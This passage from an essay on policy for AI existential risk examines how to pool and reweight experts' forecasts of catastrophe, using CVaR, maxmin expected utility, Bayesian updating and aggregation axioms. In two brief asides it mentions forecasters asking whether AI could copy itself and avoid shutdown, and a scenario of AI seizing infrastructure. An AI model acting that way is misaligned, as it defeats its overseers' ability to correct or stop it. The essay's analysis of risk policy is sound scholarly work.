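Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these probabilities in policy at all. They argue that there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the danger from asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The third is to rely on forecasters' own judgement, which a government would need some reason to trust.

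Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't provide a basis for weighting forecasts of AI catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The other is clearly better, and is the one we need for events with a probability of one in a million. Yet to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference in their scores, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

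The strength of this argument depends on the forecaster's floor, the lowest probability they ever give. By the formula, the number of forecasts needed to detect a floor grows with the fourth power of 1/floor under the logarithmic score and the sixth power under the Brier score. A floor of 20% would therefore be detectable after about 600 forecasts under the logarithmic score and 16,000 under the Brier score. So a track record could reveal a general habit of saying 20% when the truth is 0.1%, but not a habit of saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. Even so, someone who forecasts ordinary events well may forecast extinction badly.

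Pooling forecasts doesn't correct a bias that most forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that bias to be upwards. This is because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out possible reasons for underestimation because, in their view, the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

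One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to increase the risk. Forecasters add that "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vaguer one, and that people interpret such words very differently. Requiring a policy to be beneficial even if the risk is negligible has the same effect as giving all the weight to an expert who says the risk is almost zero. The argument about freedom might justify such a test for a ban on releasing AI models, but it is much weaker for public spending on safety tests.

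Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what "no protective measures" means for AI, because developers make their systems more controllable partly to satisfy customers who want controllable products. It is easier to describe a world without any effort to reduce emissions when studying climate change. Better weights wouldn't remove this difficulty with AI, since the break-even calculation starts from the case with no protective measures.

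O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the 2023 AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views. In their own survey, from June and July 2024, they asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, and only about 3% of the answers to this question named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse.

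The 3% measures what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think a catastrophe is, so it does not show that the other 97% consider the risk small. Somebody who puts extinction at 10% may still worry most about fraud or unemployment, which are happening sooner. The categories also separate existential risk from alignment and control, which accounted for another 4%, and from malicious use, which could itself cause a catastrophe. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, so, as with the AI Impacts surveys, we don't know what the others think. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a panel made up only of people willing to give a number leaves out a large part of the field, and reweighting the remaining forecasts cannot supply the missing views.

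### Revising the weights with evidence

If the reference weights are probabilities, they should change when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says how. We multiply each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

new wᵢ = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ)

where Lᵢ is the probability that expert i gave to the evidence.

Suppose the sceptics start with 90% of the weight and the concerned group with 10%. A safety test then finds a dangerous ability, a result to which the concerned group had assigned a probability of 50% and the sceptics 10%. The result was five times as likely on the concerned group's view, so the ratio of the sceptics' weight to the concerned group's becomes 0.9 × 1 to 0.1 × 5, or about 64/36. If each group's forecast of catastrophe stays the same, the effective probability at α = 50% rises from 4.1% to 14.3%.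 If the result had instead been five times as likely on the sceptics' view, the effective probability would have fallen to about 1%.

In practice, the test would also change the forecasts, so a full revision changes the weights and replaces each group's forecast with the one it would make given the result. This doesn't count the evidence twice, because the weights depend on how well each group predicted the result, while the new forecasts depend on what each group thinks the result means. The revision requires every expert to say in advance how likely the result is and what they would forecast if it occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues collected both kinds of answer for their cruxes.

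Evidence that favours one group by a factor of five may be hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a median probability of 90% to AI surpassing humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Because both groups expected this, it will barely change the weights if it happens. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

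The tournament's AI questions show how easily a revision of the weights can go too far. The domain experts gave the four outcomes probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If we treated the outcomes as independent and multiplied the four ratios, the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, which would raise a 10% weight on their forecasts to 88%. But the outcomes aren't independent, because all four reflect AI improving faster than people expected. If we counted only the ratio least favourable to the experts, their weight would rise from 10% to 19%. Neither figure applies directly to forecasts of catastrophe, because a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics tests may still be right about extinction.

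The cap also limits how much evidence can change the effective probability. At α = 50%, evidence that favours the concerned group by a factor of nine raises its weight from 10% to 50%, and the effective probability reaches 20%. Stronger evidence has no further effect unless it changes the group's own forecast. At α = 10%, the effective probability is 20% from the start, so only evidence for the sceptics can change it. More questions from the tournament and the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust a group's forecast of the risk by 2100 if that group turns out to be right about 2030.

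### Plans that reverse after a test

Even with correctly revised weights, a government that uses CVaR can make a plan and then abandon it after a result it had foreseen. Suppose an AI project has four equally likely scenarios, which could be the views of four equally trusted experts. Two are harmless and two are worrying, and an early test will show which pair includes the true one. If the result is worrying, halting costs 8, while continuing costs either 0 or 10. The government's CVaR averages the worst 50% of outcomes, weighted by probability.

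| Plan | Loss in the two harmless scenarios | Loss in the two worrying scenarios | CVaR before the test | CVaR after a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue whatever the result | 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Halt if the result is worrying | 0 and 0 | 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before the test, the worst half of the cases under the first plan consists of the loss of 10 and one loss of 0, which average 5, so continuing looks better than halting. After a worrying result, only two scenarios remain. The worst half is then the loss of 10 alone, so halting looks better. The government changes its mind even though its plan already allowed for this result.

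The reversal happens because the rule applies its pessimistic weighting again after the test. Before the test, the cap lets the rule raise the probability of the worst scenario from 25% to 50%. A worrying result raises the unadjusted probability to 50%, which the rule can then double to 100%. Minimising expected loss avoids the reversal, because continuing has the lower expected loss both before the test (2.5 versus 4) and after a worrying result (5 versus 8).

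The two groups from the adversarial collaboration can produce the same reversal. Suppose a government could plan to impose a measure that halves the risk at a cost of 6, but only if the safety test finds the dangerous ability. At α = 50% and with 90/10 weights, the plan scores 4.17 before the test and doing nothing scores 4.10, so the government rejects the plan. If the test then finds the ability, imposing the measure scores 13.2 and doing nothing scores 14.3, so the government imposes it.

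A government that foresees such a reversal may prefer not to learn the test result. In the four-scenario example, continuing without a test scores 5. Running the test scores 8, because the government knows it will halt after a worrying result. It would therefore accept an added loss of up to 3 to prevent a free safety test, which is a flaw in a rule meant for cautious people.

One remedy is for the government to commit to the best plan at the start, perhaps by writing it into law, and follow it whatever the test result. This keeps the score of 5. But after a worrying result, officials must continue a project that they would now halt if they reapplied their own rule. That would be hard to defend in public, and many people would think halting was the right response. A binding plan also prevents the government from responding to discoveries that nobody listed in advance.

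The other remedy is to evaluate the project stage by stage, starting from the end. After a worrying result, halting scores 8 and continuing scores 10, so the government assumes that it will halt. After a harmless result, the loss is 0. The government then applies CVaR to 8 and 0, each with a 50% probability, and gets 8. The plan to continue gets 10 by the same method, so halting is the better choice both before and after the test. Pichler and Shapiro (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization*, explain that such nested evaluations give a natural standard for the best decision at every stage, so a decision maker has no reason to reconsider earlier choices.

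The drawback is extra pessimism, because the caps multiply, as they do in the two-layer rule. Ten stages with a cap of 2 can multiply a probability by up to 1,024. A government that reviews its AI policy every year could end up close to the worst case, and one that reviews it every month could get there sooner. A government would need a tail share of about 93% at each of ten informative reviews to keep the total cap at 2.

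Stage-by-stage evaluation also needs a definition of CVaR after new information, and Pichler and Shapiro describe two that can disagree. The first, used in the examples above, applies the original tail share to the updated probabilities. The second updates every distribution that the cap initially allowed and uses the worst result. The second can be much more pessimistic, because some of those distributions had moved probability from the milder worrying scenarios to the harmless ones, which the test then ruled out.

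Suppose a test gives a worrying result in four of eight equally likely scenarios, and continuing in those four leads to losses of 0, 2, 6 and 10. After a worrying result, the first definition averages the two highest losses and gives 8, while the second gives 10, the highest loss. If halting leads to a loss of 9, the government continues under the first definition and halts under the second. Pichler and Shapiro regard the right definition as open to discussion, so a government would have to choose one before the test.

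## What theoretical justification the rule has

A decision rule could be called principled because it meets plausible conditions on choice, or because it is the only rule that does. Expert reweighting meets plausible conditions, but so do many other rules. The conditions that single out CVaR come from banking, and most of them don't apply to a panel of experts.

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a person who has a set of probability distributions instead of just one. This person works out an option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and judges the option by the lowest figure. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, write the value of an option f as

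J(f) = the minimum over all p in C of EU_p(f)

where C is the set of distributions and EU_p(f) is the expected utility of f under p. If utility is the negative of loss, the lowest expected utility is the highest expected loss. The rule is called maxmin expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from conditions on how a person ranks options. In words, the main ones are:

- The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are consistent (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C).
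- If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps when options change slightly.
- Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better (certainty independence).
- If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions, and isn't indifferent between all options, ranks options by the formula above for some closed, convex set C.

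The theory departs from ordinary expected utility in its last two conditions. Suppose one of two equally trusted experts is certain that AI will cause a catastrophe through an engineered pathogen, and the other is certain that AI systems will seize control of infrastructure. Either event has a loss of 100. A government can spend its whole budget on blocking pathogens, spend it all on securing infrastructure, or divide it, which halves the loss in both cases. The plain average gives all three programmes an expected loss of 50. Expert reweighting at α = 50% gives 100 for each specialised programme and 50 for the divided one.

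Uncertainty aversion allows the government to prefer the divided programme. Expected utility theory doesn't, because its independence condition applies to mixing with any option, not only with sure outcomes, so a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one.

CVaR is a special case of the maxmin rule in which C contains every distribution that the cap on reweighting allows. For expert reweighting on the illustrative panel of ten at α = 20%, these distributions put the probability of catastrophe between 0.25%, the mean of the two lowest forecasts, and 52.5%. The government would use 52.5% to judge a policy that a catastrophe makes worse, and 0.25% to judge one that a catastrophe makes better, such as a bet that pays only in a catastrophe.

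Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem holds whether C contains only the pooled forecast of 14.65% or extends up to 70%. It shows that the person acts as if they had some set of distributions, but provides no basis for choosing the set.

### Aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity

The same formula appears in Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987, which assumes that people know the probabilities. In that theory, people are averse to risk because they give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, not because each extra unit of loss hurts more than the last. CVaR replaces a chance x of losing more than some amount with the weight min(1, x/α), which Amarante and Liebrich (2023), in *Distortion Risk Measures*, call a distortion function. At α = 20%, a 10% chance counts as 50%. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, note that every risk-averse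 preference in Yaari's theory is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail shares.

Yaari's theory requires a single probability distribution, so a government that follows it has to merge the experts' forecasts first, which hides their disagreement. The theory can therefore support outcome reweighting but not expert reweighting. Ambiguity aversion supports expert reweighting because it applies when the government doesn't know which distribution is right, and the experts' disagreement is part of the reason it doesn't know.

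Even then, α combines how doubtful the reference weights are with how much the government dislikes doubt. Crès and colleagues discuss this problem for maxmin expected utility in general. Someone whose set contains a single distribution may have precise information, or may have little information and not mind. They accept that a set of weights on experts can reflect both the experts' reliability and the decision maker's attitude. So two governments that agree completely about the experts could still choose different tail shares without either being mistaken. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, proposes a framework that separates the pooling of beliefs from the decision rule, which would make it easier to see where two such governments differ.

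### What follows from respecting agreement

Economists usually test a method of combining opinions against the Pareto condition, under which the decision maker should think one option is at least as good as another if every expert does. Crès and colleagues explain that when the decision maker and the experts each have a single probability distribution and share the same losses, the condition holds for all choices if and only if the decision maker's distribution is a weighted average of the experts', which is the pooled forecast.

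Unanimity is not enough to produce a worst-case rule, because a government that always followed the most optimistic expert would also respect unanimity. Crès and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition, "Expert Uncertainty Aversion". If every expert rates an option at least as highly as some weighted average of their ratings of other options, the decision maker must do the same.

In the example with three programmes, both experts rate the divided programme the same as the average of the two specialised ones, so the government may rate it higher than that average but not lower. A government that went by whichever expert was more optimistic about each programme would give each specialised programme a loss of 0 and the divided one a loss of 50, which breaks the condition.

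Crès and colleagues prove that the condition holds if and only if there is a closed and convex set Λ of weights on the experts such that, written in losses,

R₀(f) = the maximum over all λ in Λ of λ₁R₁(f) + … + λₙRₙ(f)

where Rᵢ(f) is expert i's expected loss from option f and R₀(f) is the decision maker's figure. Expert reweighting has exactly this form. They also show that combining the experts' final figures gives the same answer as combining their full probability distributions. A government therefore needs only one number per expert for each policy, provided that the experts use the government's losses.

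When Λ is small, the number of experts on each side affects the result. Crès and colleagues compare a case where nine experts say 40% and one says 10% with a case where one says 40% and nine say 10%. If Λ contains all possible weights, the range is 10% to 40% in both cases, and a government worried about the event acts on 40%. Expert reweighting at α = 50% gives 40% in the first case and 16% in the second.

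Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives the same formula without the stronger condition. He looks for one method that works for any set of expert opinions, and requires that the decision maker's rating of an option depend only on the experts' ratings of that option. This requirement and ordinary unanimity together imply the formula, with the same Λ for every set of opinions. Expert reweighting has a fixed Λ because its caps don't depend on the forecasts.

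However, Hill's theorem needs at least three possible states of the world, and "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are only two. For two states, he gives a counterexample, a rule that averages the highest and lowest of the experts' ratings. This rule meets both of Hill's conditions, but no fixed set of weights can reproduce it, because the highest and lowest ratings each get half the weight, whichever experts gave them. On the panel of ten, it gives an effective probability of 35.05%. A government could make the theorem apply by distinguishing extinction from lesser disasters, which adds a third state.

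### Experts who differ in values or give ranges

The theorems above assume that everybody agrees on the losses. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, let a society's members differ in both their values and their probabilities. The society averages its members' values and takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions, each of which is a weighted average of the members' own. The society respects only some kinds of unanimity among its members. One kind is agreement about how likely events are, which *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adapts under the name "Likelihood Pareto".

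An example in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows why unanimity needs limits when values differ. A reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in one state and −70 in another, and would give Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each can point to a plausible probability that favours the reform. But their average utility from the reform is −20 in both states. They agree only because Ann is considering the high end of the range and Bob the low end. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) finds that it is hard to respect full unanimity without ignoring somebody, even when society can represent its members' beliefs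 very flexibly.

A government can avoid most of this trouble by asking experts only for probabilities and assigning the losses itself. If it instead asked which policies they preferred, it could not tell an expert who thought extinction unlikely from one who cared unusually little about it.

Kurata and Nakamura's main result concerns experts who share values but give ranges instead of single probabilities. Earlier work by Danan and colleagues had shown that each of society's probabilities must be a weighted average of probabilities that the experts find plausible. Kurata and Nakamura add that, for every way of picking one plausible probability from each expert, society must keep at least one weighted average of the picks. If each expert gives a single forecast, one weighted average is enough. But if all the experts find everything from 1% to 19% plausible, society must keep the whole range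 and can't replace it with the midpoint of 10%.

This gives a panel's organiser a reason to record ranges when experts won't commit to a number. It doesn't apply to an expert who thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely to be right, because she does have a single forecast, 10%. In Kurata and Nakamura's model, society may also leave two policies unranked. A government that has to choose must add a rule such as maxmin, and the resulting complete ranking satisfies only a weaker version of their condition.

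A government that distrusts the whole panel could question unanimity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) points out that a decision maker can reasonably depart from unanimity if she thinks she should be more pessimistic than every expert. Expert reweighting doesn't allow this, because the probability it produces never exceeds the highest forecast.

*Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2026) derives ambiguity aversion from a market whose traders each maximise expected utility but have different beliefs. A single ambiguity-averse trader can represent all of them, whereas a single trader with an averaged belief generally cannot without some adjustment to the economy. Norman chooses the ambiguity-averse trader whose beliefs depart least from an ordinary probability distribution while still reproducing the market's prices and trading volumes. Because the result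 is about how to describe a market, it does not establish how a government should decide. It also assumes that people can trade claims on every possible state of the world, but nobody could collect on a claim that pays out if humanity goes extinct.

### From some set of weights to the capped set

None of these theorems determines a particular Λ. The set could contain just the reference weights, which gives 14.65% on the panel of ten, or every possible weighting, which gives 70%. CVaR uses all the weightings in which no expert's weight exceeds wᵢ/α. Amarante and Ghossoub characterise a wider class, "non-linear pools", which assign influence to groups of experts as well as to individuals. On the panel at α = 20%, CVaR gives any one expert an influence of 50% and any two an influence of 100%. But the class also includes quantiles such as the median, which is unaffected by how pessimistic the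 most pessimistic experts are, so CVaR's membership is a weak argument for using it.

Requiring equal treatment of the experts might narrow the choice. If the government has no reason to trust one expert more than another, swapping their forecasts shouldn't change the result. With two experts, each expert's weight must then range from ½ − d to ½ + d for some d, which is the range CVaR uses at α = 1/(1 + 2d). If the weights can range from 25% to 75%, for example, α is two thirds. Crès and colleagues report that Gajdos and Vergnaud derived a symmetric range of this kind for two experts.

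With more experts, many different rules treat them all equally. Suppose a rule can give any one member of the panel of ten a weight of 50%, but must divide the rest equally among the other nine. This rule treats the experts equally and has the same maximum weight as CVaR at α = 20%, but its effective probability is 39.25% instead of 52.5%.

Another possible justification is that the reference weights may be wrong, but that each expert's correct weight is at most 1/α times the reference weight. Taken literally, this is an odd belief, because it implies that any expert might deserve no weight and that the largest possible underestimate is the same multiple for everyone. A government may be much surer of the weight it gives a group with a long forecasting record than of the weight it gives newcomers. It would then want a different multiple for each group, and the resulting set of allowed weights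 would no longer be the one CVaR uses.

Bayes' rule provides a better argument for the cap. Suppose the reference weights are the government's probabilities that each expert is right, and the government then learns a fact to which it had given a probability of at least α. The probability that expert i is right and the fact is true can't be more than wᵢ, so expert i's new weight can't be more than wᵢ/α. Conversely, the government would arrive at any given weights λᵢ within these caps if it learned a fact to which each expert i had given the probability αλᵢ/wᵢ. The probability of that fact under the reference weights is α.

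CVaR's set therefore contains every weighting the government could hold after a discovery it now considers at least α likely. On the panel at α = 20%, the worst such discovery is one that the experts at 35% and 70% were sure of and the other eight thought impossible. It would rule out those eight and leave an effective probability of 52.5%. Under this interpretation, a government could publicly explain α as the probability of the most surprising news it wants to be ready for. The interpretation also explains why the multiple is the same for everyone and why an expert's weight can fall to zero.

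But it doesn't explain why the government should act now as if the bad news had already arrived. An equally likely discovery could rule out everyone except the two most optimistic experts, leaving a probability of 0.25%. If an inquiry would change only the experts' weights, the average over all its possible results is still 14.65% before the government learns anything. Real evidence is also unlikely to separate the experts so cleanly, judging by the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration.

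The choice of Λ also comes up outside AI. In *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012) study how to divide research funding when experts disagree about how effective a technology could become. They too treat the right way to combine the experts' opinions as ambiguous, and their model includes the decision maker's attitude to that ambiguity.

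### Axioms for expected shortfall

Wang and Zitikis, who call CVaR expected shortfall, prove that a measure of financial losses satisfies four axioms if and only if it is CVaR at some tail share (apart from a constant multiple). The table shows what each axiom means for a bank and would mean for a panel.

| Axiom | For a bank's losses | For a panel of equally weighted experts |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A position that loses at least as much in every scenario needs at least as much capital | If every expert's expected loss is at least as high, so is the result |
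| Law invariance | Capital depends only on the probability of each size of loss | Swapping two experts' figures changes nothing |
| Prudence | Estimates that approach the true loss don't end up understating the capital needed | Almost no restriction |
| No reward for concentration | Two positions that both do worst in the same crisis get no discount when held together | If the same group is the most pessimistic about two dangers, the combined result is the sum of the separate ones |

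Monotonicity is as reasonable for experts as it is for banks. Law invariance is reasonable if the reference weights capture everything that matters about the experts. This condition is the same as the equal-treatment requirement.

The proof relies mainly on the last axiom, and the tail share equals the probability of the crisis that axiom refers to. Wang and Zitikis give an example from 2009, when three American share indices had their worst losses on the same six of 252 trading days. A regulator that wants to give no discount for holding all three, and accepts the other axioms, must use CVaR with a tail share of about 2.4%. They say they designed this axiom for bank capital rules, which aim to stop firms from claiming that a portfolio is diversified when its parts would collapse together. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*,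 call the axiom "arguably quite strong" and derive CVaR from a milder condition, though it too concerns losses that peak together.

The axiom is somewhat plausible for experts, since adding the two results seems sensible if the same two people are the most pessimistic about both pathogens and loss of control. But nobody on the panel is asking for a discount, so the reason for insisting on the axiom doesn't apply. A government also has no equivalent of the regulator's crisis from which to work out how large the pessimistic group should be.

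A more serious difficulty is that the proof doesn't work for a panel. Wang and Zitikis assume that probability can be divided as finely as one likes, but each member of a panel of ten is an indivisible block of 10%. A rule that gives half the weight to the two most pessimistic experts and half to the other eight, shared equally within each group, satisfies all four axioms on the panel but isn't CVaR at any tail share. Its effective probability is 28.8%. Conversely, CVaR at α = 25% violates the last axiom on this panel, because no group of experts has a total weight of exactly 25%.

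Prudence doesn't exclude the rule that gives 28.8%, because the panel of experts is finite. Amarante and Liebrich show that a coherent risk measure of the type in Yaari's theory is prudent only if it ignores some outcomes that have a positive probability. Otherwise, a bank could offset its losses with enormous speculative gains on ever less likely events. CVaR ignores the most optimistic experts, but prudence gives a government no reason to do so, because a panel of ten can't provide ever less likely events.

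Attaching a roulette spin to each expert would make the blocks divisible and restore the missing assumption. But law invariance would then require the government to treat a 10% chance on the wheel exactly like a 10% chance that a particular expert is right. That would erase the difference between risk and ambiguity, which was the reason for reweighting the experts.

*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) gives a newer derivation based on fairness. Two institutions toss a coin to decide who takes which of two losses. The toss may add risk for both, and the central axiom requires that a side payment agreed in advance can remove the added risk. For example, if one loss is a certain 100 and the other is zero, the institution with no loss can pay the other 50. CVaR satisfies this axiom, but an average of two CVaRs at different tail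 shares doesn't. The derivation also needs prudence and a few standard conditions to arrive at CVaR alone, and it too assumes that probability is infinitely divisible. Experts don't bear the losses they forecast and have nothing to trade, so the fairness argument doesn't obviously apply to them.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the government should act on the pooled forecast. If the reference weights are the government's probabilities that each expert is right, the pooled forecast is its own probability of catastrophe. Doubt about the weights doesn't change this advice. Suppose a government finds it equally plausible that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration deserves a weight of 10% or 50%. The Bayesian would tell it to use the average, 30%, which gives an effective probability of 6.1%.

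This objection is harder to answer for CVaR than for maxmin expected utility in general. The decision-maker in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory has no single probability distribution to use instead, but CVaR requires reference weights, so a government that uses it already has everything it needs to calculate the Bayesian answer.

Crès and colleagues defend using a set of probabilities by asking how a decision maker can be sure that one probability is correct when experts disagree. On this view, reference weights are a starting point, not a settled belief, which fits the equal split in the adversarial collaboration. A government that considered every weight from 10% to 50% acceptable would act on a catastrophe probability of 10.1%, the same figure CVaR gives with a reference weight of 30% and α = 60%.

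The reply gives a good reason not to trust the weights completely, but it is a less convincing defence of a precise cap. A government that can't tell whether the right weight is 10% or 50% is unlikely to know that it can't be higher than 50%.

The disagreement is over whether a divided programme can be better than both specialised ones. Under any fixed weights, its expected loss is halfway between theirs, so a Bayesian can't find it strictly better than both without changing the losses, for example because humanity could recover from a disaster half as large. If the losses already account for that, someone who still prefers to divide the budget is willing to accept a higher expected loss so that the outcome doesn't depend on which expert is right. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions make that preference coherent, but they don't show that a government ought to have it.

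### The case against ambiguity aversion

Much of the support for ambiguity aversion comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because these people would have to think that red and black each have a less than even chance there.

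Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that ambiguity-averse choices are mistakes, and that economists shouldn't build a theory of rationality around them. People who choose this way can refuse free information or let sunk costs affect their decisions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also objected that the sets of probabilities in these theories aren't beliefs in any useful sense, because there is no satisfactory way to update them. They explained Ellsberg's result as a misplaced habit. In ordinary life the person offering a bet may know or control the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds, and people carry this caution into experiments where nobody is cheating.

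Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the strange behaviour reflects trade-offs that naturally arise when probabilities are unclear. For example, the government would accept an extra loss to prevent a free safety test because both remedies for its plan reversals have drawbacks. Whether this is a tolerable trade-off or a sign that the rule is irrational depends on how much one values having a plan that one will never later want to reverse.

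Expert reweighting handles updating better than a bare set of probabilities does, because the government can revise the reference weights by Bayes' rule and then reapply the caps. But reapplying the caps also causes the reversals, so updating this way makes the complaint about information harder to answer.

The explanation based on suspicion may count in favour of caution about AI, because a government has more reason to suspect bias in the forecasts than in an urn filled by a neutral experimenter. Some forecasters work for companies that would lose money if governments took the danger seriously, and others have built careers on warning about it. But the government doesn't know in which direction the forecasts might be biased, and expert reweighting protects it only against forecasts that are too low.

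## Comparison with adopting the most pessimistic credible forecast

A government that mainly fears forecasts that are too low can use the highest-forecast rule, which is simpler than expert reweighting because it needs neither reference weights nor a tail share α. On the panel of ten, the rule gives an effective probability of 70%. The calculations for this panel and the variations below are illustrative.

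### When the two rules agree

For a single catastrophe, expert reweighting returns the highest forecast whenever α is no larger than the reference weight w of the expert who made it. The cap lets that weight rise to w/α, which is then at least 1, so the expert can take all the weight. If α is larger than w, some weight has to go to other experts, and the result is lower unless they give the same forecast. The two rules therefore agree on the panel of ten at every α up to 10%. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about samples, where the estimated CVaR is the largest of N observations if the tail share is below 1/N.

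With a tail share of 5%, conditional value-at-risk equals the highest forecast for any panel of up to 20 equally weighted experts. For the 1,489 answers in the latest AI Impacts survey, it is the average of the roughly 74 most pessimistic.

Two rules with the same effective probability can still recommend different policies. The measure discussed earlier would cut the risk to 7% according to the expert at 70%, and halve it according to everyone else. Under the highest-forecast rule, the government uses the forecasts of the expert at 70% both with and without the measure, so the measure is worth 63. Under expert reweighting at α = 10%, the government switches to the expert who started at 35%, who is the most pessimistic once the measure is in place. That expert then expects 17.5%, so the measure is worth only 52.5. If it costs 60, the government adopts it under the first rule and rejects it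 under the second. With α this small, the rules are certain to agree on policy only if the same expert expects the highest loss from every option.

### How far one expert can move the result

Suppose a newcomer who forecasts 99% joins the panel, and every member again gets the same weight. The table shows the effect on the panel of ten and on a panel of 100 in which ten people give each of the original forecasts.

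| Panel | Highest forecast | Expert reweighting, α = 20% | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts | 70% | 52.5% | 14.65% |
| Ten experts and the newcomer | 99% | 80% | 22.3% |
| 100 experts | 70% | 52.5% | 14.65% |
| 100 experts and the newcomer | 99% | 55.5% | 15.5% |

On the small panel, expert reweighting barely reduces the newcomer's effect. The reweighted estimate rises by 27.5 percentage points, while the highest forecast rises by 29. The most pessimistic 20% of 11 members is only 2.2 people, so the newcomer makes up almost half of the tail. On the large panel, the tail contains 20.2 people, and the reweighted estimate rises by three points.

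We can work out a general limit from the cap. Suppose expert i, with reference weight w, raises a forecast from p to p′ and nobody else changes theirs. Write R for the effective probability before the change, R′ for the effective probability after it, and λ for the weight that expert i has in the worst weighting after the change. If we apply that same weighting to the old forecasts, the average is R′ − λ(p′ − p). It can't be more than R, because R is the highest average that any permitted weighting gives for the old forecasts. Since λ can't exceed w/α,

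R′ − R ≤ (w/α) × (p′ − p)

At α = 20%, an expert with a weight of 10% can move the conditional value-at-risk by at most half a point for each point of change in their forecast. On a panel of 100 equally weighted experts, the limit is a twentieth of a point. Under the highest-forecast rule, the expert with the highest forecast moves the result by a full point, however large the panel.

By a similar argument, a newcomer can change CVaR by at most about w/α times their forecast, which is 45 percentage points for the panel of ten and five for the panel of 100. The actual changes are smaller because the newcomer displaces people who were already pessimistic.

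In *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree* (2014), Athanassoglou and Bosetti defend a limit of this kind. They study a government that consults experts on solar energy research but doesn't know how to weight them, and they bound the total weight that any group of experts can receive. They say this checks any one group's influence and "guards against outlier opinions". Their bound has a different shape from CVaR's but serves the same purpose.

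Capping an expert's weight limits her influence only if the losses are capped too. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that for a broad class of coherent risk measures, including CVaR, a tiny share of cases can move the result by any amount if those cases are extreme enough. This can't happen while the government assigns the losses itself, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. But suppose the government lets each expert supply a loss as well as a probability. If the expert who forecasts 1% assigns the catastrophe a loss of 100,000 because it would prevent all future generations, her expected loss is 1,000, and the panel's result at α = 20% rises from 52.5 to 535. The plain average has the same weakness and rises from 14.65 to about 115.

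Some of this sensitivity is deliberate. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) cites work by Cont and colleagues which found that CVaR estimated from past data changes much more than value-at-risk when one observation is added. But it also notes that CVaR was meant to remedy value-at-risk's lack of sensitivity to risk. A government that wants to take the most worried experts' warnings seriously needs a rule whose result depends at least partly on how worried they are.

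### Exaggeration and packing the panel

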